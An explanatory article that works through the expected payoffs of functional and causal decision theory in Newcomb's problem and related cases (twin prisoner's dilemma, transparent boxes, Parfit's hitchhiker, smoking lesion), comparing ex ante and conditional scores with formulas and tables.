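# Expected payoffs of functional and causal decision theory in Newcomb and blackmail problems

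## The two theories and two ways to score them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should pick the act with the highest expected value, but they disagree about how to calculate that value when somebody has already predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. Causal decision theory (CDT), which Allan Gibbard, William Harper, Brian Skyrms, David Lewis and others developed from the 1970s on, counts only what an act would cause. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory*. They proposed that an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure, and so should treat accurate predictions of its choice as varying with that choice.

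### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $20 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $0 = $10.

The probabilities can depend on the act, and forgetting this easily leads to mistakes. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she should not study, because studying will spoil her fun whether she is going to pass or fail. Suppose she values passing at 1 if she studies and 5 if she does not, and failing at −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. Suppose also that she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. Studying is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) =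 −0.6. She should study, even though not studying has the higher value both if she passes and if she fails.

Nobody disputes the student's case, because studying causes the better chance of passing. The dispute is over cases where an act is correlated with a good outcome but does not cause it.

### Newcomb's problem

The best known of these cases comes from the physicist William Newcomb. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 as a conflict between two principles of choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Nozick imagines a being with a superb record of predicting people's choices. There are two boxes, A and B, and a player may take both or only B. Box A holds $1,000. Before the player chooses, the being puts $1,000,000 in B if it predicts that the player will take only B, and leaves B empty if it predicts that the player will take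 both.

Philosophers call taking only B "one-boxing" and taking both boxes "two-boxing". The case for one-boxing is that one-boxers nearly always find the million and two-boxers nearly never do. The case for two-boxing is that the contents of B are already settled, so taking A as well adds $1,000 whatever B contains.

Nozick gave no figure for the being's accuracy. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) notes that the player only has "enormous confidence" in the being. Later writers have supplied figures, such as the 99% used by Yudkowsky and Soares. Nozick also closed a loophole by specifying that the being leaves B empty if it expects the player to decide by a coin flip or something similar.

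*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) sets out conditions that a case must meet to count as Newcomb's problem. One is that the predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. A good overall record does not guarantee this. If 99 players in 100 take two boxes, a predictor who always guesses "two boxes" is right 99% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer, so players have no reason to think that one-boxing goes with a full box. Neal also requires that nothing players know, including the progress of their own deliberation, should change their estimate of the accuracy for either choice. Players must also care only about their own money from this one episode, and not about building a reputation for later rounds or what the predictor or other players end up with.

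M is the large prize of $1,000,000, K is the small sum of $1,000, and p is the predictor's accuracy. Accuracy is the probability that the prediction matches what the agent does or, if the predicted situation never arises, what the agent would have done in it. Dollars stand for utility, or how much the agent wants an outcome, so twice the money is worth twice as much to the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the same convention. This simplification matters little because, as Neal points out, one can always adjust the sums until the utilities have the intended ratios.

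### Causal decision theory

A CDT agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, it may not know whether B is full, but it knows that its choice will not change this. It therefore assigns the same probability to B being full whichever act it considers, and so it two-boxes.

To compare this theory with others, Yudkowsky and Soares write expected utility in a form that all of them share:

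EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here a is an act, x is what the agent has observed, the oⱼ are the possible outcomes and U gives the utility of each. The term P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) is the probability of oⱼ in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a after observing x. The theories differ in how they interpret the hooked arrow, that is, in how they construct this scenario.

An example from the same paper shows why it matters how an agent imagines its possible acts. An agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learned that a sensible agent had picked up the $1, we would suspect it had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if we ask what would happen if the agent picked up the $1 instead of the $100, we conclude that it would be $99 poorer. Evidential decision theory (EDT) imagines learning that the agent had taken each act, and picks the act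 that would be the best news. Causal and functional decision theorists both think an agent should ask what would happen, but they disagree about what to hold fixed when asking.

For CDT, the paper gives the answer in the notation of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causal diagrams:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximizes E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, V is the payoff and E is an expected value. ACT and OBS are the variables for what the agent does and what it observes. The operator "do" stands for an intervention, which sets ACT directly to a, recalculates every variable that can be reached by following the arrows from ACT, and leaves the others unchanged. In the diagram for Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition has arrows to its act and to the prediction,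 the prediction has an arrow to the contents of B, and both the contents and the act have arrows to the outcome. No path leads from the act to the contents, so setting ACT to "one box" changes the outcome but not the chance that B is full.

Other versions of CDT do not use the diagrams. Gibbard and Harper used the probabilities of statements of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen", while Lewis averaged over hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions recommend the same acts wherever their background assumptions hold. Yudkowsky and Soares need only one assumption from the diagram, that the act is independent of the prediction.

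### Functional decision theory and subjunctive dependence

FDT treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function, the agent's decision procedure, which takes in beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. The agent asks which output of this function would lead to the best result. If the same function is also computed elsewhere, for example in a predictor's model of the agent, a different output would appear there too.

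Yudkowsky and Soares explain the link with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, but both work properly and both are adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too. Neither calculator affects the other, and their results agree because both compute the same sum. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares call the behaviour of each *subjunctively dependent* on that function.

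The paper argues that two calculators would agree even without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share much of their history, so the paper imagines moving one to the far side of the universe, where another species has discovered arithmetic on its own. The displays would still agree. Ordinary causation is a special case of this dependence, since a scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's display would write something else if the display were different. Coincidence does not count. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would have left the Tokyo one pink.

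A predictor who works from an accurate model of the agent is like the other calculator. The model need not be perfect. A calculator can malfunction, and an observer can misread the display, yet one display remains good evidence about the other; an accuracy below 100% loosens the link between choice and prediction in the same way without cutting it. The formula for FDT puts the intervention in a new place:

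FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximizes E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

The expression in quotation marks (underlined in the paper) names a variable in the agent's model of the world. This variable stands for the procedure's output, and the agent can reason about it before knowing its value. G must now include what depends on that output as well as what causes what. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output to the act and to the prediction. When the agent sets the output to "one box", the probability that B is full becomes p, and when it sets it to "two boxes", the probability becomes 1 − p. An FDT agent therefore one-boxes if the predictor is reliable. It doesn't need to believe that a signal travels back in time, just as someone can trust the two calculators without believing that one sends messages to the other.

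The formula leaves much unspecified. A function's output for a given input is mathematically necessary, so an FDT agent who imagines a different output is imagining something impossible, like a world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of how to reason from such a supposition. They assume that the agent already has a correct diagram, and say that how to construct one from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a later presentation of FDT, adds that a complete theory also needs a way to tell how similar two algorithms are.

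The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the gap is serious. His *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that mathematicians do reason from false suppositions, but only to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. By that standard, "if FDT recommended two-boxing, B would be empty" and "if FDT recommended two-boxing, B would hold a million" are both true. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who two-boxes here", which is an ordinary supposition about a possible agent, and Schwarz sees no reason why Yudkowsky and Soares did not use it. The difficulty barely affects the arithmetic in simple problems with a stipulated accuracy, because the stipulation supplies the probability that FDT needs. It matters more when the problem doesn't specify what the predictor's forecast depends on.

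FDT also handles observations differently from CDT, and this causes most of the sharpest disagreements between the theories. A CDT agent that observes x discards every scenario in which x is false and compares acts within the rest. An FDT agent that observes x chooses what its procedure outputs for the input x, but still considers scenarios in which it would have seen something else. It can therefore reject an act because, if its procedure had favoured that act, it would probably not have observed x.

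Strictly, the formula varies one output at a time. Suppose an agent might find B full or empty, and has two available acts in either case. It then has four possible policies, where a policy is a rule that specifies an act for each possible observation. An agent that follows the published formula and sees B full compares two outputs for "full", and treats its own output for "empty" as another uncertain quantity. Yudkowsky and Soares say in two footnotes that they would rather have the agent compare whole policies, that they used single outputs to keep the explanation simple, and that as far as they can tell the difference matters only in problems with several agents. Updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT that Wei Dai first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, picks the policy with the highest expected value under the agent's prior probabilities, which are those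 it held before observing anything.

### When the theories agree

In most everyday decisions the theories give the same advice. Yudkowsky and Soares state a condition that guarantees it: everything correlated with the act is caused by the act, leaving aside the agent's own decision procedure, on which the act of course depends. Under that condition

E(V | a) = E(V | do(a)) = E(V | do("FDT(P, G)" = a))

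and it makes no difference whether the agent conditions on the act, as in EDT, or intervenes on the act or on the output. The student meets the condition. Studying goes with passing because it helps her to pass, and nobody has set the exam according to a forecast of whether she would study.

A predictor violates the condition because the act correlates with the prediction without causing it. But CDT and FDT can agree even where the condition fails. In the smoking lesion problem, a standard example, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of cancer, so EDT in its usual form recommends abstaining. CDT and FDT agents both smoke, because neither the act nor the output of the decision procedure affects who has the lesion. The two theories can disagree only if something outside the agent's causal control depends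 on the agent's decision procedure, as an accurate prediction does.

### Two scores

Suppose a neighbour owns a machine, and using it for a day is worth $100 to a borrower. She lends it only to people she predicts will pay her $10 afterwards. She cannot enforce the payment, she will never meet the borrower again, and her predictions are right nine times in ten. How well does a borrower who pays do compared with one who does not?

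The borrower's options can be scored before the neighbour makes her prediction or after the borrower has the machine. Before the prediction, a borrower whose policy is to pay has a 0.9 probability of getting the machine and nets $90 from it, for an average of $81. A borrower whose policy is not to pay has a 0.1 probability of getting it and keeps the full $100, for an average of $10. These averages are *ex ante expected values*, which measure a policy before the prediction is made, given that the prediction varies with the policy. Once the borrower has the machine, paying leaves $90 and not paying leaves $100. These are *conditional expected values*, which measure an act given what the agent has already observed. Paying scores $71 higher by the first measure and $10 lower by the second, and both calculations are correct.

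The conditional score is easy to work out for the borrower with the machine in hand, who knows what the neighbour predicted. In Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem, the player cannot see into box B, so the score depends on how probable the player thinks it is that B is full, and on whether that probability may differ between the two acts. A causal decision theorist uses the same probability for both acts, while an evidential decision theorist lets it differ. The phrase "given what the agent has observed" is therefore not enough by itself to determine the score in the original problem.

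Either score can be applied to either theory. One can calculate the ex ante value of a policy that a CDT agent would follow, or the conditional value of an act that an FDT agent would perform. But each theory fits one score more naturally. A CDT agent takes its observations as given and maximizes from there, which matches the conditional score. UDT maximizes the ex ante score by definition, and FDT comes close to doing so when the prediction actually depends on the agent's procedure. A comparison that uses one score without discussing the choice therefore tends to favor the theory that fits it.

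Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT outperforms its rivals in "utility achieved", the utility an agent can expect on average if it faces the same dilemma repeatedly. This is an ex ante score, because the average includes the occasions on which the predictor has already left B empty. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that authors on all sides say one theory beats another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. He argues that the expected values CDT and EDT use internally are unsuitable for this comparison, because they rank acts rather than theories, and because they would judge each theory by its own standard. He proposes scoring a theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility in a population if a policy-maker could get everyone in it to follow d.

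That is close to the ex ante score, except that Sjölander lets the prediction change only as far as the switch of theory would cause it to change. A predictor who reads body language or neural activity might detect the effects of the switch, but one who relies on age, sex and education would make the same forecasts as before, however accurate those forecasts had been in the old population. The ex ante score as defined above assumes that the prediction tracks the policy, which may not hold for a given predictor.

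Much of the dispute between the two theories depends on which score a writer uses. In the blackmail case, for example, Schwarz argues that someone who already faces the blackmailer does better by following CDT, and that FDT looks better only if one also counts its followers' lower chance of being blackmailed.

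## Payoffs in Newcomb's problem and its variants

In Newcomb's problem, if box A holds $1,000, box B may hold $1,000,000 and the predictor is right 99% of the time, an FDT agent expects $990,000 and a CDT agent expects $11,000. Yet taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only box B, whatever the predictor has put in it. Much the same is true for two prisoners who think alike, for a version of the problem with transparent boxes, and for a hitchhiker who must convince a driver that he will pay her. Each case uses M = $1,000,000, K = $1,000 and accuracy p = 0.99, except where other accuracies are given for comparison.

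### The standard problem

An agent whose policy is to take only box B gets M if the predictor is right about it, which has probability p, and nothing if the predictor is wrong. An agent whose policy is to take both boxes is sure of K, and gets M as well if the predictor is wrong, which has probability 1 − p. The ex ante expected values are therefore

One-boxing: pM = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

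Two-boxing: (1 − p)M + K = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

An FDT agent also assigns these values to the two outputs of its procedure. An EDT agent assigns the same values to the two acts, unless it is already certain which one it will perform. In the EDT calculation, Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for one-boxing instead of $990,000, the figure they correctly give for FDT.

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff by (2p − 1)M − K, which is $979,000 here. The two policies have equal expected payoffs at p = ½ + K/(2M) = 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip for one-boxing to do better. Each percentage point of accuracy raises the one-boxer's expected payoff by $10,000 and lowers the two-boxer's by the same amount.

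| Accuracy p | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, although one-boxers would then average $199,000 more than two-boxers. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would still take one box. The accuracy above which one-boxing has the higher expected payoff is low because the large prize is so much larger than the small one. It would rise to 0.55 if the large prize were only ten times the small one, and to 0.75 if it were only twice the small one.

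The formulas assume that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave a threshold that does not need this assumption. If the predictor is right about one-boxers with probability p₁ and about two-boxers with probability p₂, one-boxing earns p₁M and two-boxing earns (1 − p₂)M + K, so one-boxing earns more when the average of p₁ and p₂ exceeds 0.5005. A predictor who always guesses "two boxes" has p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1, which gives an average of 0.5, slightly below the threshold. With this predictor, one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000.

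### What a CDT agent calculates

A CDT agent uses a single probability for both acts. If q is its probability that B is full, then

One-boxing: qM

Two-boxing: q(M + K) + (1 − q)K = qM + K

Two-boxing is better by exactly K, whatever q is. The accuracy p does not appear in either line, so improving the predictor cannot change the decision. Some philosophers have thought that a perfect predictor must be an exception, because the player is then in effect choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Howard Sobel with the causal reply that a one-boxer facing a perfect predictor is certain to get the million, but would still have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Lewis likewise said he would take the thousand however reliable the prediction was.

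The agent can choose without a value for q, but it needs one to calculate its expected payoff. A CDT agent that knows its own theory knows that it will two-box, and that the predictor has very probably foreseen this, so its q should be about 0.01. By its own calculation, two-boxing is then worth $11,000. This matches the ex ante expected payoff, so a CDT agent can estimate its payoff correctly. It disagrees with FDT only about what it would have received by taking one box, which is $10,000 according to CDT and $990,000 according to FDT.

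The theories also disagree when an agent is sure it will one-box. Such an agent should set q at about 0.99, and the causal formula then values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $991,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an FDT agent would still not switch to two-boxing at the last moment, because it never combines the act of two-boxing with its present confidence that B is full. It would two-box only if its procedure gave a different output, and in that case the predictor would probably have left B empty.

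CDT's expected payoff of $11,000 may be wrong for one kind of predictor. Neal argues that almost perfect accuracy is possible only if the predictor simulates the player's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation would be conscious, a player could not tell whether she was the real player or the simulated one. If she is the simulated one, her choice causes the real box to be full or empty, so Neal concludes that CDT also recommends one-boxing. That would close the gap between the theories' expected payoffs at the highest accuracies, but not for a cruder predictor, and even at p = 0.6 the gap is $199,000.

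### The dominance argument

Two-boxing gives the better result whether B is full or empty, so the causal calculation does not need q. One act *dominates* another if it has the better outcome in every possible state of the world. The standard argument for two-boxing relies directly on dominance, so it seems to require no theory of expected value.

The principle is false when stated that broadly, as the example of the student who talked herself out of studying for her exam showed. *Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, gives the example of an extortionist who will smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays him $10. Whether the windshield ends up broken or whole, she is $10 better off if she hasn't paid, so refusing dominates. But she should clearly pay, because a new windshield costs $1,000 and paying prevents him from smashing hers.

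Causal decision theorists repair the dominance principle by applying it only to states that the agent knows she cannot influence. This rules out the state of the windshield but allows the contents of box B. The argument for two-boxing then has two premises. The first is that it is never rational to choose an act that another act dominates over such states. The second is that two-boxing dominates one-boxing over such states in Newcomb's problem.

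*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* makes the same point with a friend who has seen inside the box and can signal which choice would be better. The friend will signal "take both" whether B is empty or full, so the player knows the advice in advance and can follow it even if she has no such friend. This is a strong argument if the question is which act would pay more given what is in the box. It has no bearing on how often a player with a given policy finds a full box, since the friend signals only after the prediction has settled what is in B.

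Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the restricted principle assumes what is in dispute. Saying that two-boxing is better "in the same state" means imagining that the agent's act changes while the prediction does not. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. On their account, each way of imagining alternative acts has its own notion of dominance. If the agent conditions on the act, as in EDT, then not smoking "dominates" in the smoking lesion problem. If the agent varies the output of its procedure and lets accurate predictions follow, two-boxing no longer dominates. They conclude that dominance is not a neutral test and that one should compare theories by how much utility they tend to achieve.

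The reply works as a defence, but it doesn't give FDT an equally strong dominance argument when the predictor is 99% accurate. Suppose the possibilities are divided by whether the predictor is right or wrong. If the predictor is right, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If the predictor is wrong, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. Neither act is better in both states, so the case for one-boxing depends on weighting the payoffs by the probability of each state, unless the predictor is perfect and the second state drops out.

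Spencer and Wells recommend two-boxing but think that causal dominance is false. In one of the cases that lead them to this view, an agent can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes containing $100 between them. If a reliable predictor expects her to take one of the boxes, the predictor puts the $100 in the other. If the predictor expects her to take the envelope, each box gets $50. Since the boxes average $50 whatever the predictor has done, at least one of them always has a causal expected value of $50 or more, so CDT never recommends the envelope. But an agent who takes a box will probably find it empty. Spencer and Wells hold that a rational agent must take the envelope, and they develop such cases into counterexamples to causal dominance.

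They then base a better argument for two-boxing on a link between rational choice and the value an act would actually yield. In Newcomb's problem, the player knows which act would pay more as things stand. In the envelope case, she knows only that one of the boxes would pay more, not which one, so she has no such basis for choosing. If they are right, two-boxing can be justified without the dominance principle, but that principle alone is a weak reason to two-box.

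### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The prediction in Newcomb's problem need not come from a predictor. Lewis imagined two prisoners in separate rooms, each with a transparent box holding $1,000 that he may take or leave. If a prisoner leaves his box, his partner receives $1,000,000. Leaving the box counts as cooperating and taking it as defecting, and the payoffs to one prisoner are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
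|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If its columns were labelled "B is full" and "B is empty", this table would describe Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same amounts for an agent and her psychological twin, who reason in the same way but cannot communicate. Let p now be the probability that the twin makes the same choice as the agent. At p = 0.99, cooperating has an expected payoff of pM = $990,000 and defecting has one of (1 − p)M + K = $11,000. The break-even point is again p = 0.5005. A CDT agent assigns the same probability q to the twin cooperating whichever act she chooses, so she values cooperating at qM and defecting at qM + K, and defects. If the twins always make the same choice, two CDT agents receive $1,000 each and two FDT agents receive $1,000,000 each.

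Lewis concluded that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are the same problem. He argued that all that matters in Newcomb's problem is that the million depends on some process that could be used to predict the agent's choice and that the agent cannot affect. The process may run before, during or after the choice, and it may consist in watching a replica of the agent, such as an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of beads on an abacus. Another person in the same predicament is a poor replica, but the required predictive accuracy is only 0.5005, so an ordinary fellow prisoner might be good enough. José Luis Bermúdez has disputed that the two problems are the same, and Céspedes (2013) defends Lewis against him in *There are replicas and replicas*. Their disagreement does not affect the payoff calculations.

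The formula pM gives an FDT agent's expected payoff from cooperating only if the partner's choice depends on the same decision procedure as the agent's. A correlation between their choices is not enough. If two strangers make the same choice 60% of the time because both are tired, an EDT agent may treat its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate, but an FDT agent has no more reason to cooperate than a CDT agent.

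The threshold is also higher in most prisoner's dilemmas than in Lewis's. In the version in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a prisoner who confesses serves five years if the partner also confesses and none if the partner stays silent. A prisoner who stays silent serves eight years if the partner confesses and one if the partner also stays silent. With an 80% chance that both choose alike, the average sentence is 0.8 × 5 = 4 years for confessing and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years for staying silent. The two averages are equal when that chance is two-thirds. The threshold is higher than in Lewis's version because defecting gains more relative to the benefit of the partner's cooperation. Lewis's prisoners gain only $1,000 by defecting, while the partner's cooperation is worth $1 million.

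### Transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares use Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B if she predicts that the agent would take only B *after seeing both boxes full*, and otherwise leaves B empty.

Neal points out that if the predictor simply has to forecast the act, there may be no correct forecast, or more than one. Someone who takes both boxes when B is full and only B when it is empty will falsify any forecast, and someone who does the reverse will fulfil any forecast. The rule in Drescher's version avoids this because the predictor has to forecast only how the agent would respond to a full box. A forecast counts as correct if it gets that response right, even when B turns out to be empty.

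An agent now needs a response to each of two observations, so there are four possible policies. The box is full with probability p if the agent's policy is to one-box on "full", and with probability 1 − p if it is to two-box on "full".

| If B is full | If B is empty | Calculation | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take B only | Take B only | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
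| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take B only | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 | $10,010 |

An agent gains nothing by taking only an empty box and leaving $1,000 behind, so FDT recommends the policy in the first row and CDT recommends the one in the third. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate the expected payoff of a single output, with an unknown probability that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B empty. For two-boxing on "full", they get $10,010 plus up to $990, though the first number appears in the paper as "$110,00". If the agent would also take both boxes when B is empty, the total is $11,000.

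An agent that sees that B is full gets $1,000,000 by taking B alone and $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. These expected values are conditional on what the agent sees and involve no uncertainty, so CDT recommends taking both. EDT does too, because an agent that can see the million learns nothing more about it from its own choice. Only FDT recommends taking B alone and giving up the visible $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that taking both is the more common view among philosophers.

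The two scores are consistent because the ex ante value of a policy is an average of conditional values, weighted by how often each observation occurs. A two-boxer gets $1,000 more than a one-boxer in front of a full box, and they do equally well in front of an empty one. But the two-boxer sees a full box only 1% of the time, compared with 99% for the one-boxer. The entire $979,010 difference in ex ante value comes from these weights.

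It is debatable whether FDT should still count those weights after the agent has seen the box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) models each theory as an operation on a causal diagram that includes both the agent's policy and its act. In this analysis, FDT one-boxes here because it does not condition on what the agent has observed, and its unusual notion of dependence plays no part. A version of CDT that chose a policy by its physical effects, also without conditioning on the observation, would one-box too, because the prediction depends on the policy.

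The twin dilemma works differently in MacDermott and colleagues' model. If the agent thinks of changing its policy as a physical change in itself, such as a change in how its own copy of a program compiles, the twin's copy stays the same and the agent defects. If it thinks of changing what the program does wherever it runs, the twin changes too and the agent cooperates. FDT therefore differs from CDT in two ways, and on their analysis the transparent-box problem tests one and the twin dilemma tests the other.

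Comparing payoffs with box B opaque and transparent also gives the value to each kind of agent of seeing inside it. An FDT agent averages $990,000 when B is opaque and $990,010 when it is transparent. Seeing inside is worth $10 to it because one time in a hundred it finds B empty and takes the $1,000 it would otherwise have left. A CDT agent averages $11,000 either way. An EDT agent's average falls from $990,000 to $11,000, because it one-boxes only when it can't see inside B. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has an exercise in which a demon threatens to reveal the contents of the box unless the player pays £100,000, and EDT advises paying. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a serious fault in EDT because, they argue, a rational agent should never expect to lose by learning something.

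### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man stranded in the desert who will die unless a passing driver takes him to the city. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, the driver will take him only if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 for her when they arrive. She can't make him pay, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying. Rescue is worth M to him.

If death counts as 0, a man who will pay is rescued with probability p and keeps M − K, while one who won't is rescued with probability 1 − p and keeps M:

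Paying: p(M − K) = 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010

Not paying: (1 − p)M = 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Once in the city, an agent ends up with $999,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it does not, so neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent pays. An FDT agent pays, because its output for "I have arrived in the city" is what the driver was trying to find out in the desert. The case of the neighbour with a machine to lend is the same problem with smaller stakes. With M = $100, K = $10 and p = 0.9, these formulas give the $81 and $10 found for the two kinds of borrower.

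Payers average $979,010 more than non-payers, the same gap as in transparent Newcomb, because each outcome for the hitchhiker is worth exactly $1,000 less than the matching outcome with the boxes. Taking only B when it is full pays $1,000,000, while reaching the city and paying leaves $999,000. Taking both boxes when B is full pays $1,001,000, while reaching the city and not paying leaves $1,000,000. An empty B still leaves the $1,000 in A, while death leaves nothing. Subtracting the same amount from every outcome doesn't change the difference between the two policies' averages. For the same reason, the gap is still $979,010 if death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, as it does for Yudkowsky and Soares, rather than as 0. Payers then average −$10,990 and non-payers −$990,000.

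Both gaps equal (2p − 1)M − pK and reach zero at p = M/(2M − K), or about 0.50025. The gap in standard Newcomb is $10 smaller and its threshold is slightly higher, because the one-boxer can't see when B is empty and so gives up the $1,000 every time. The hitchhiker pays only if the driver has rescued him, and the agent with transparent boxes leaves the $1,000 only if B is full.

Many people who would take both transparent boxes nonetheless feel that the hitchhiker ought to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this difference to framing. One story draws attention to the money left in the box, and the other to death in the desert and the betrayal of someone who has saved your life. They infer that intuitions about such cases deserve little trust. Another explanation is that people who favour paying care about gratitude or keeping their word. If keeping his promise is worth more than $1,000 to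 the hitchhiker, paying has the better effects even once he is in the city, and CDT also recommends it. The two problems are equivalent only if the hitchhiker cares about nothing but his life and his money.

The driver detects lies, so she learns whether the man believes he will pay. His belief matches what he will do only if he knows himself well enough, which Yudkowsky and Soares assume. A CDT agent who sincerely but wrongly expected to pay would pass her test 99 times in 100, keep the $1,000 and average $990,000, more than the honest payer does. The $10,000 calculated above is the average for a CDT agent that understands its own theory.

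### The smoking lesion

According to FDT, the agent's decision procedure influences whether it gets the million in all the cases so far. The smoking lesion problem has the same numbers but no such influence. The agent gains $1,000 by smoking and $1,000,000 by not dying of cancer. 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it get cancer, whether or not they smoke.

Suppose half the population has the lesion. The expected value of the agent's health is then 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,000, and smoking adds $1,000 under either theory. No prediction depends on the agent's policy, so smoking also raises the ex ante score by $1,000, and there is no break-even accuracy. CDT and FDT agents both smoke and average $501,000.

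EDT is the theory that arguably goes wrong in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose an EDT agent believes that smokers nearly always have the lesion and abstainers nearly always lack it. Conditioning on the act then gives about $11,000 for smoking and $990,000 for abstaining, the same figures as for two-boxing and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so the agent abstains. CDT also treats the two problems alike, but takes the extra $1,000 in both. FDT treats them differently because only the predictor models the agent's decision procedure. A CDT agent that could bind itself in advance would also treat them differently, since a promise to one-box would cause the box to be full, while a promise not to smoke would not prevent cancer.

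In the smoking lesion example, the lesion is supposed to work by making people enjoy smoking, so an agent who knew her own tastes would already know whether she had the lesion and would learn nothing more from her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to suppose that she doesn't know her own preferences. In their full calculation, an FDT agent with a taste for smoking reasons that her output controls what she does only if she has the lesion, so the gain from smoking is $1,000 multiplied by the probability of the lesion, and she still smokes. They add that the example is unfair to EDT, since nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, and the correlation that deters them from smoking would disappear. They recommend that philosophers stop using the example.

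### Both scores for every case

In the table, q is the agent's probability that B is full or that the twin cooperates. The conditional columns give the value of each theory's recommended act for an agent in the named situation.

| Case | FDT, ex ante | CDT, ex ante | FDT's act, conditional | CDT's act, conditional | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, B unseen | $990,000 | $11,000 | qM | qM + $1,000 | 0.5005 |
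| Twin prisoner's dilemma | $990,000 | $11,000 | qM | qM + $1,000 | 0.5005 |
| Transparent Newcomb, B seen full | $990,010 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | 0.50025 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | $989,010 | $10,000 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.50025 |
| Smoking lesion, half have it | $501,000 | $501,000 | $501,000 | $501,000 | none |

For the first two cases, the conditional columns use the same q for both acts, as CDT does. An evidential decision theorist would instead use p for one-boxing and 1 − p for two-boxing. This gives the ex ante figures again, because an agent that has observed nothing has no reason to treat its own case as different from the average.

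The large differences in the ex ante columns depend on how closely the prediction follows the agent's policy. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when an agent switches from a one-boxing theory to a two-boxing theory. Sjölander calculates that the two-boxing theory has the higher average payoff in Newcomb's problem whenever Δ is below K/M, which is 0.001. A predictor who follows the agent's policy with 99% accuracy has a Δ of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, nearly a thousand times what one-boxing requires. But a predictor who uses only age and education has a Δ of zero. If such a predictor fills the box for 70% of a group, its members average $700,000 by switching to one-boxing and $701,000 by switching to two-boxing.

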